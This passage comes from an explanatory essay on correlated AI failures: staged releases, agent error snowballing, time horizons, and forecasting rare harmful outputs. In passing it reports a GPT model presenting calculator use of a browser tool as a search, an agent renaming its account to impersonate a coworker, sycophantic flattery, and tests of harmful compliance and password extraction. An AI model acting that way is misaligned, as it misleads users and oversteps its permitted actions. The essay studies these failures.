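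The GPT-4o update lasted about five days, but it affected every request to the model once the release was complete. Because the update was released and withdrawn gradually, the faulty version produced roughly four days' worth of GPT-4o replies. The routing error would have affected only about 1.2 days' worth of Sonnet 4 requests by 4 September, even if 16% had been misrouted throughout those last six days. This comparison measures exposure rather than harm, since many of GPT-4o's replies were probably fine.

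### Releasing an update to 1% of users first

In a *staged release*, a developer gives an update to a small share of users, checks for problems, and then extends it to everyone. If an update makes 2% of replies fail on a service with ten million requests a day, a full release causes 200,000 failures a day, while a release to 1% of users causes 2,000. If the developer takes five days to find and repair the fault either way, the staged release reduces total failures from a million to 10,000.

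But a fault may also take longer to detect when an update goes to a smaller group of users. Suppose a service normally gets 10,000 complaints a day, give or take about 100, and one in 1,000 failures leads to an extra complaint. If the update goes to everyone and the fault adds 200 complaints a day, twice the usual variation, engineers might just notice it after a day. If the update goes to only 1% of users, engineers expect 100 complaints a day from that group, give or take ten, and the fault adds two. The extra complaints would take 100 days to stand out as clearly.

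The table assumes that engineers notice a fault once the extra complaints reach twice the usual variation, and then need two days to repair it.

| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **2% of replies fail:** time to notice | 1 day | 100 days |
| Failures before anyone notices | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures during repair | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| **20% of replies fail:** time to notice | about 15 minutes | 1 day |
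| Failures before anyone notices | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures during repair | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |

Releasing the update to 1% of users first limits the failures during repair, and helps most when the fault is obvious. It doesn't reduce the number of failures before detection in this example, because engineers need the same number of complaints either way. No company would wait 100 days for complaints to reveal the subtler fault, so the engineers would probably release the update to everyone after a week with few complaints. They could detect the fault sooner with a more sensitive measure, such as automatic tests with known answers.

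Anthropic was already deploying changes to small groups first in 2025, but this did not prevent the three faults. For 24 days the routing error affected only about 1% of requests, much like a small trial, and Anthropic didn't identify it. Then a separate change to how engineers distributed traffic made it much worse. The fault in the shortcut appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a small trial with little traffic might never have triggered it. To find faults like these, developers have to repeat their checks under full load and after later changes to the system.

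A short trial also misses slow effects. A flattering reply may please someone today and contribute to a bad decision a month later. A week-long trial can't measure that later effect, however many people take part.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Three changes to Claude Code caused more problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that they affected Claude Code and two related products, but not direct access to the models.

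| Change | Intended benefit | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Faster replies | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Lower cost and delay | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | Less wordy output | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

The deletion was supposed to happen once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it happen at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made earlier choices. As with sticky routing, once the fault affected a user, it kept affecting them. It would not have affected people who never left a session idle for more than an hour.

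Many of Anthropic's staff used different builds of the program from the public, which made the problems harder for them to notice. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

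Some users investigated for themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm all her claims. Users can compare an agent's behaviour before and after a change more easily with detailed logs than from memory.

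### When a shared fault is easier to find and repair

A shared fault can be easier to notice and repair than many separate ones. Suppose 100 companies each run their own model and get 100,000 requests a day, and each model has a different fault that makes 2% of replies fail. By the same arithmetic as above, each company needs 100 days to notice its fault, and by then there have been 20 million failures across all the companies. If the companies share one faulty model and pool their complaints, they notice after one day and 200,000 failures. One repair then works for everyone, as when Waymo changed how its whole fleet handles power cuts.

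Obvious faults can be short-lived. On 27 November 2026, requests to the model Claude Fable 5.2 were producing errors. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had identified the cause by 10:34 UTC and deployed a fix by 10:40. The errors may have started before the first notice, but they were still much shorter-lived than the routing error, which lasted 30 days.

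The advantage depends on people recognising the failures and connecting them. Slightly worse answers are harder to recognise as a failure than a server's error message, because they look like ordinary bad answers. In both of Anthropic's incidents, overlapping faults each harmed many people but affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation and the causes weren't obvious.

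A central repair can also introduce another shared fault, as Anthropic found when it removed an old workaround. Restoring an earlier version can't undo what people did while the faulty one was in use, such as stopping a medicine.

Some faults have no clean earlier version to restore. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and some of the models' outputs containing these words ended up in later training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding agent. A harmful habit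 could spread across several generations of a model in the same way.

### Changes in release practice

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use. After the Claude Code incident, it also promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to roll out risky changes gradually after a period of observation. The 2026 faults were in the coding product, not the servers, so they are not evidence that the 2025 measures failed.

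OpenAI has also found a way to test an update on many realistic requests without showing users the answers. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the replacements contain each kind of misbehaviour. This would avoid waiting for complaints to accumulate in a 1% trial, provided the graders look for the right kinds of misbehaviour.

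*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares a simulation's predictions with the rates of misbehaviour observed after release. In 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got seven right. The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

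Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one. A simulation on separate servers could miss a fault like Claude's routing error for the same reason. It also replaces only one reply, so it could miss harm that builds up over many conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with ten million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 50 times daily.

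OpenAI now publishes safety results even for modest updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for instance, covers an October update with sections on health, factual errors and deceiving users. Later that month the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's tests the updated model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

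OpenAI knew about these drawbacks and released the update anyway. That may be a reasonable trade if flattery does more harm than the extra factual errors, but OpenAI shows the error rates only in a graph, without giving the numbers. The update also affects some paying customers, who get the new Luna when they reach their message limit for the main model.

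## Errors that follow one another in a long agent task

An update changes a model's internal state for many users at once, but an agent's internal state also changes during a single task, even if the developer changes nothing. At each step, the program that runs the agent gives the language model its context, a record of the task so far that includes the model's earlier outputs and the results of its actions.

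If an agent writes down a wrong delivery date, later steps may rely on it. For example, the agent may book a courier for the wrong day without making any new mistake. The wrong date may also make new mistakes more likely, because a language model tends to continue a record in the same way, including its errors.

### Three tasks of a hundred steps

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step of a steady task, regardless of earlier errors. In a snowballing task, the error rate also starts at 1% but rises to 10% after the first error. In a mixed task, one run in ten has a 10% error rate throughout and the other runs have no errors.

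| | Steady | Snowballing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no errors | 36.6% | 36.6% | 90% |
| Average errors per run | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Average errors in runs that have any | 1.6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Expected harm if harm is the square of the number of errors | 2 | 37 | 11 |

The chance of no errors in the steady task is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The snowballing task has the same chance, because its error rate rises only after the first error. On average, a snowballing run has 0.63 first errors and 36.6 steps after a first error. At a 10% error rate, those steps add about 3.7 errors, for a total of 4.3 per run.

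If a single error ruins the whole task, the steady and snowballing tasks each fail in 63% of runs, and the mixed task fails much less often. If someone has to correct each error at a fixed cost, the steady and mixed tasks cost the same and the snowballing task costs four times as much.

Suppose the user can tell whether a run was clean and repeats the task until one is. The steady and snowballing tasks take 2.7 runs on average. For the mixed task, the number of runs depends on why some are bad. If the bad runs went to a faulty server, a new run will probably reach a different server and has a 90% chance of being clean. If one task in ten is too hard for the agent, retrying that task will rarely help, because only about one run in 38,000 would be clean.

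Agents often get the same result when they repeat a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites METR tests in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A second attempt therefore helps less than an agent's average success rate suggests.

The *hazard rate* at a step is the chance of failing there, given success at every earlier step. If failure means the first error, the hazard rate is 1% at every step of both the steady and the snowballing task, so it can't reveal the snowballing. In the mixed task, it falls from 1% to about 0.15% by step 20. It falls because most of the bad runs have already failed and dropped out of the calculation, not because any run has become more reliable.

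### Wrong answers placed in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors lead to further errors by giving language models a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". At each turn, it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

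Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that wrote 67 instead of 57 and then correctly added 10 would be marked wrong only once. Their measure therefore counts only new errors, and the rate of these errors rose as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen simply because the context was getting longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explained part of the drop. But at the same context length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

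Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it was full of errors. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, whether the examples there are good or bad.

Reasoning made more difference. When Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Telling Gemma models to work step by step did not have the same benefit.

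Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed existing descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). This is much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be influenced by the first one or may make it each time for the same reason.

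### Tests on other tasks and newer models

Later experiments suggest that reasoning does not always solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, seeing one wrong solution cut the accuracy of most of the openly available models by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 52% to 18%.

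The strongest models in the study did much better. GPT-5 lost about three points and Gemini 3 Pro about two, averaged over four sets of competition problems. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so effects this small are uncertain.

The history in Sinha and colleagues' experiment contained only totals, which a reasoning model could ignore, whereas the drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment contained whole lines of argument. When models solved an arithmetic puzzle after seeing a wrong draft, their solutions were structurally closer to that draft than solutions written without one. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate this effect.

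The number of earlier errors also matters. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models' performance fell by 10–42% after one mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. In a test of seven openly available models on multiple-choice questions, over 75% of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. For these models, the snowballing example in some cases exaggerates how much a single error raises the error rate, but the rate does rise.

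Errors can become more frequent in one part of a long task and not in another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, number 400 records, add pairs of integers and notice repeated codes. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. The hazard rate for errors in noticing repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, partly because the hardest repeats, those with long gaps between occurrences, could appear only late in the task. The model was no worse at noticing repeats with short gaps later in the task, but it wrongly reported many more new codes as repeats.

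Serval then raised one of the model's own record numbers by ten. In all 20 runs the later numbers stayed ten too high, so they clearly inherited the error. When each message instead began with the correct number, every run recovered within two steps.

### Whether an agent has a half-life

METR measures agents on tasks of different lengths, where length means how long a person takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate per minute of human time could explain METR's results. An agent with a time horizon of h would then complete a task of length t with probability

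S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes a day-long task half the time has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

The formula predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the measured figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The formula fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the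 time.

The same data have a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on when in a task the agent fails. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length like a chess opponent's rating. In its simplest form, the agent's chance of success is h/(h+t), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. This formula fits the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

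In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k],

where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. It is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on.

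The three formulas give very different answers for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | h/(h+t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The formulas differ most for very short tasks, where failures are rare and the data provide little information. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can't safely use the 50% horizon to work out how long its tasks should be.

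### How different tasks can imitate a falling hazard

A curve that falls slowly doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

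METR's tasks probably do differ in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimated how difficult each of 228 METR tasks was for AI and found that difficulty did not rise linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. For example, going from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be quite a small improvement.

Zhao proves that the usual success curve, however precisely METR measures it, cannot rule out a rising hazard. The curve can rule out a constant or falling one, but only if success drops steeply enough as tasks get longer. Most models' curves are not that steep, but repeated runs can help test whether hazards are constant. If a task has a constant hazard of z per minute, a run of t minutes succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt). This is also the chance of success on one task twice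 as long with the same hazard. So if hazards are constant within tasks, two runs of the same two-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a four-hour task does. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both figures are 25%.

If the hazard rises during a task, an agent that completes the first half of a four-hour task without failing is more likely to fail in the second half than it was in the first. An agent is then more likely to succeed twice at a two-hour task than once at a four-hour task. If the hazard falls, the opposite is true.

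When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. In an older set of results, they suggested that the hazard rose for the five strongest models. The evidence in a newer set was mixed. The hazard appeared to rise for three of five strong models when Zhao compared runs started at different times, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

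The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If two runs start together on the same faulty server, they will fail together more often, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs started at different times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a four-hour task begins like a two-hour one. If four-hour tasks are more than twice as hard as two-hour tasks, the hazard will seem to rise even if agents do not get worse as they work.

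Zhao's work is a single-author preprint, so I would not treat a rising hazard as established. The work does, however, remove most of the support for a falling hazard. To settle the question, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### Clearing the context

Suppose the snowballing agent makes its first error at step 50. If it carries on, it will make an average of five more errors in the remaining 50 steps. If someone corrects the error and clears it from the context, the agent's error rate returns to 1%, and it will make an average of about 1.4 more errors, including any that snowball from a new mistake. Clearing the context doesn't change the error rate in the steady task or in a bad run of the mixed task, where it stays at 10%.

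Sinha and colleagues tried a version of this with a Gemma model by keeping only the most recent turns in its context, and accuracy improved considerably. But the running-sum task is unusually suited to this remedy, because the model needs only the last total and the next word. An agent halfway through a large program may need a decision from 200 steps ago.

Clearing the context also doesn't fix errors outside it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong entry in a plan, such as the wrong venue for a day. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 finish the task and counted how many of the next few entries ended up right.

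With the original history, 50% did. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct entry, the figure fell to 44%, perhaps because the models treated that part of the work as done. When they left the error in the history and added a note with the correct value, the figure was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful information.

Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the error as a success instead of deleting it, so their experiment doesn't show that deletion would do the same harm. The note also worked better than the warnings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, probably because it included the right answer and not just a warning that something was wrong. In practice, someone would have to know the right answer before writing such a note.

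### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. Returning to one made before an error removes the error from the context and lets the agent try again. This works well when the error was due to bad luck, as in the steady task. But if the agent made a bad plan because of a weakness in its weights or a misleading instruction, it will probably make a similar plan again.

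Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. A language model read the logs and judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These numbers are rough because they are the model's estimates, and nobody restored the runs to test them.

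The checkpoint also has to predate the fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run. If an agent went wrong at 18% and noticed at 85%, restoring a checkpoint from the halfway point would bring the error back.

Restoring the agent may not undo its actions either. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. If an agent has already made a payment, a restored copy may have no record of it and may pay again.

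### Checking with a fresh instance

A fresh instance of the same model can check the work without having read the agent's earlier mistakes, which removes self-conditioning as a cause of correlation. It still has the same weights, so it may share the agent's weaknesses and fail on the same tasks. If it reads the agent's whole record first, some of the self-conditioning may return.

Starting a solution afresh can work better than revising it. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but rose when it solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer. Asking a model to check itself within the same context is less promising. Sinha and colleagues found that this helped Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new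 errors while checking.

An independent checker would often have evidence against an error to find before a run fails. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained such evidence before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that models could not reliably locate the first mistake, as marked by people, in runs of 20 to 200 steps. A checker that detects only the final symptom can't show the user which checkpoint to go back to.

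Another option is to limit how far an error can spread. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that divide a task into parts, each with its own context, so that a mistake in one part doesn't influence unrelated decisions. The parts still have to exchange results, so a wrong result can pass from one to another. An ordinary program can catch some of these errors by comparing a result with the database or the original order. The program doesn't share the model's weaknesses, but it can check only what someone has thought to specify.

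## Estimating the rate of joint failures from limited tests

Most of the joint failures described so far were discovered only after they had happened. To estimate their rate in advance, a company has to rely on tests, and even a very large test may contain little evidence about them.

### Ten million decisions in 300 days

Suppose a company's program makes ten million decisions over 300 ordinary days without a failure. If failures were independent, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about three in ten million.

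But suppose half of all decisions fail on any day with a distribution shift, and the test included no such day. If shifts occur independently with probability q each day, the chance of 300 days without one is (1−q)^300. This equals 5% when q is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the daily chance of a shift is about 1%. Up to 0.5% of decisions could therefore fail in the long run, or 50,000 in ten million instead of three.

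The test covers ten million decisions but only 300 days, so making more decisions each day would not lower the bound on shifts. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 days without a shift, or more than eight years. Testing at 100 hospitals at once would provide 30,000 separate observations in 300 days if each hospital's shifts come from its own scanners, but still only 300 if they come from a software update that reaches every hospital on the same day.

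Even the 1% bound holds only if future days resemble past ones. A test that ran from February to November provides no evidence about January, and a scanner manufacturer that changed nothing during the test may change something the month after.

### Effective sample size

The formula that made nine judges worth about two independent votes also applies to test inputs. If every pair among m inputs from the same day has error correlation ρ, the m inputs are worth

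m / [1 + (m−1)ρ]

independent inputs. This is the effective sample size. As m grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.01 a single day is never worth more than 100 independent inputs. The table applies the formula to the ten million decisions, about 33,300 a day, and treats the days as independent of one another.

| Error correlation within a day | Effective sample size of one day | Effective sample size of 300 days |
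|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 970 | 291,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 |

ρ is hard to estimate because the correlation may come entirely from rare bad days, as at the clinics. A company that estimated ρ from 300 ordinary days would then get roughly zero and conclude that its effective sample size was ten million. The formula cannot correct for correlation that appears only under a shift the test did not include.

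The same problem limits the experiments in which Bhardwaj and colleagues ran pairs of agents on thousands of tasks. They checked whether a failure on one task predicted failures on the next ten, and found that any such dependence would reduce the effective sample size by at most about 13%. Their 6,000 tasks per condition were equivalent to at least 5,200 independent ones. But all the tasks ran on one day, so the experiments provide only one sample of anything that changes from day to day, such as updates to a provider's servers.

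### Choosing a measure of joint failure

Joint failures in a test can look very different depending on whether they are measured by the joint-failure rate, its ratio to the independent prediction, the error correlation or the odds ratio. The invented pairs below all have an odds ratio of 100.

| Failure rates of A and B | Both fail | Ratio to independent prediction | Error correlation | B fails when A has failed |
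|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 35.6% | 2.2 | 0.81 | 89% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.38% | 38 | 0.38 | 38% |
| 1% and 10% | 0.91% | 9.1 | 0.27 | 91% |

The pair in the last row has the lowest correlation, but B is almost useless as a backup for A. B fails ten times as often as A, so their correlation could not exceed 0.30 even if B failed every time A did. The last column is the relevant measure for choosing a backup, while estimating harm requires the joint-failure rate.

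Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. For each pair of agents in their handoff experiment, they took the tasks that at least one agent failed and calculated the share that both failed. This overlap was 74% when the second agent ran on a different model from the same company and 79% when it ran on another company's model. The difference was statistically significant, but it does not show that buying from another company makes failures more correlated. The model from the same company was weaker and failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for the other company's model, and these extra failures lowered the overlap. The odds ratios, as described earlier, did not reliably differ.

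The odds ratio is better for comparing pairs that fail at different rates, but it can be very unstable when failures are rare. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the overlap fell to 29% while the odds ratio rose to about 1,490, the highest in the study. Grok never failed alone, so the raw odds ratio would have been infinite. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore added one half to each count, which is standard practice. Adding one instead would have halved the estimate to about 750. They warn against comparing the 1,490 figure with the odds ratios from the main experiment.

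The number of joint failures expected under independence also depends on how the tests are grouped. Suppose two programs each fail ten of 100 tests, and five of those failures are on the same tests. If the programs failed independently, we would expect one joint failure, and five is more than four standard deviations above that. But if all the failures are among 20 edge cases, the expected number within that group is 10 × 10 / 20 = 5. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analysed edge cases separately from ordinary tests.

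Separate estimates for each kind of input also help when a shift changes only how common each kind is. In this example, both programs fail together on a quarter of edge cases, so if edge cases rise from 20% to 60% of inputs, joint failures should rise from 5% to 15%. This calculation works only for kinds of input that the test includes.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. *Extreme-value* methods try to forecast them from how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to harmful answers. A language model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply with some small probability. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test prompt, so even a prompt that the model always refuses in the test provides some information.

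The researchers assume that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law. For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer with probability 10^-8, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The tenfold increase in prompts halved the exponent, so the method would forecast 10^-2 for the riskiest of 10,000 and 10^-1 for the riskiest of 100,000. To make the forecast, the researchers convert the probabilities to a scale on which this relationship is linear, fit a line to the ten highest converted values, and extend it.

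To test the method, they generated prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Claude, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores and not just the highest.

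Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more complete answers to each prompt and searched them for a revealing word, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

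Many tiny risks can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. This calculation treats the answers as independent once each prompt's probability is known, which is reasonable if the server draws each answer separately. But it doesn't give the chance that many answers will be harmful together.

A company could adapt the method to joint failures by scoring each day on the share of its fleet that failed, then extending a line through the ten worst days. The ten million decisions would then provide only 300 scores, none from a day with a shift. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study shifts.

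### When the test lacks a kind of input

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse why these forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is noise from using only a few high scores. If the scores follow a straight line, a forecast from ten scores for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is too high on average, as if the deployment were about 4.6 times its actual size. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The shape of the tail can also cause error, since the forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than the line among rarer inputs.

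The forecast can also be badly low if the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contain many traps, and the rest contain none. If a kind of input has frequency ε, the chance that a test of M inputs lacks it and a deployment of N inputs includes it is

(1−ε)^M × [1 − (1−ε)^N].

For a test of 96 grids and a deployment of 1,920, this is about 82%. In those cases, the forecast is based entirely on how the agent behaves without traps.

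Forecasts can be too low on real prompts as well. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested 11 models with 44 prompts at a time. The true value was typically between five and 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

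One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits the training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, the typical forecast error on new passwords fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3.

A more accurate forecast does not by itself make a model safer. In an early version of the password experiment, training improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In their first training runs on real toxic prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into asterisks. A gentler method left the models able to answer normally and improved the forecast for 33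 of 40 new sets of prompts, though by less.

They also examined forecasts when test and deployment prompts differ. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment contained riskier kinds, the typical error before training rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training on the same split reduced the typical error to about 0.7 orders of magnitude. But the researchers had samples of the deployment prompts to train on, so the experiment shows how to prepare only for a shift that is expected.

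Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. If two prompts in a million belong to a new and dangerous kind, the overall mix has barely changed, but a deployment of a million prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one. If a company knows that every level of high risk is at most, say, ten times as common in deployment as in the test, it can account for the shift by forecasting as if the deployment had ten times as many prompts. To know this, it needs some evidence about deployment that the test can't provide.

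### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Without assuming a shape for the tail, an engineer can calculate the range of joint-failure rates consistent with the measurements. If two components each fail on one in 1,000 inputs, their joint-failure rate could be anything from zero to 0.001. At 0.001, the backup fails whenever the primary does, so individual rates alone can't guarantee that a backup helps at all.

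The same approach applies to agents that must all succeed. The chance that they all do is at least one minus the sum of their failure rates, or zero if that is negative. For four agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance is at least 80%. If each succeeds only 75% of the time, the bound is zero, because each task could have exactly one agent that fails.

Bhardwaj and colleagues obtain a better guarantee by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. In their example, four agents running on the same model each attempted 717 tasks. They put a confidence interval around each agent's success rate and each pair's joint success rate, making the intervals wide enough to all hold at once with 95% confidence. They then compute the lowest probability that all four agents succeed, considering every way to assign probabilities to the 16 possible combinations of success and failure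 that fits within the intervals.

With individual and pair rates, the guaranteed reliability was 0.2455. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116, without assuming anything about why the agents' failures were linked. All four agents succeeded on 53% of the tasks. If the 14 rates had been known exactly, the guarantee would have been 0.527, so most of the gap between the guarantee and the observed success rate comes from having only 717 tasks.

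In this example, counting directly would have worked better. Because all four agents attempted the same tasks, the observed 53% supports a 95% lower bound of about 50%. The certificate is more useful when nobody has run the full combination, such as when a company has tested every group of three agents but not all four together.

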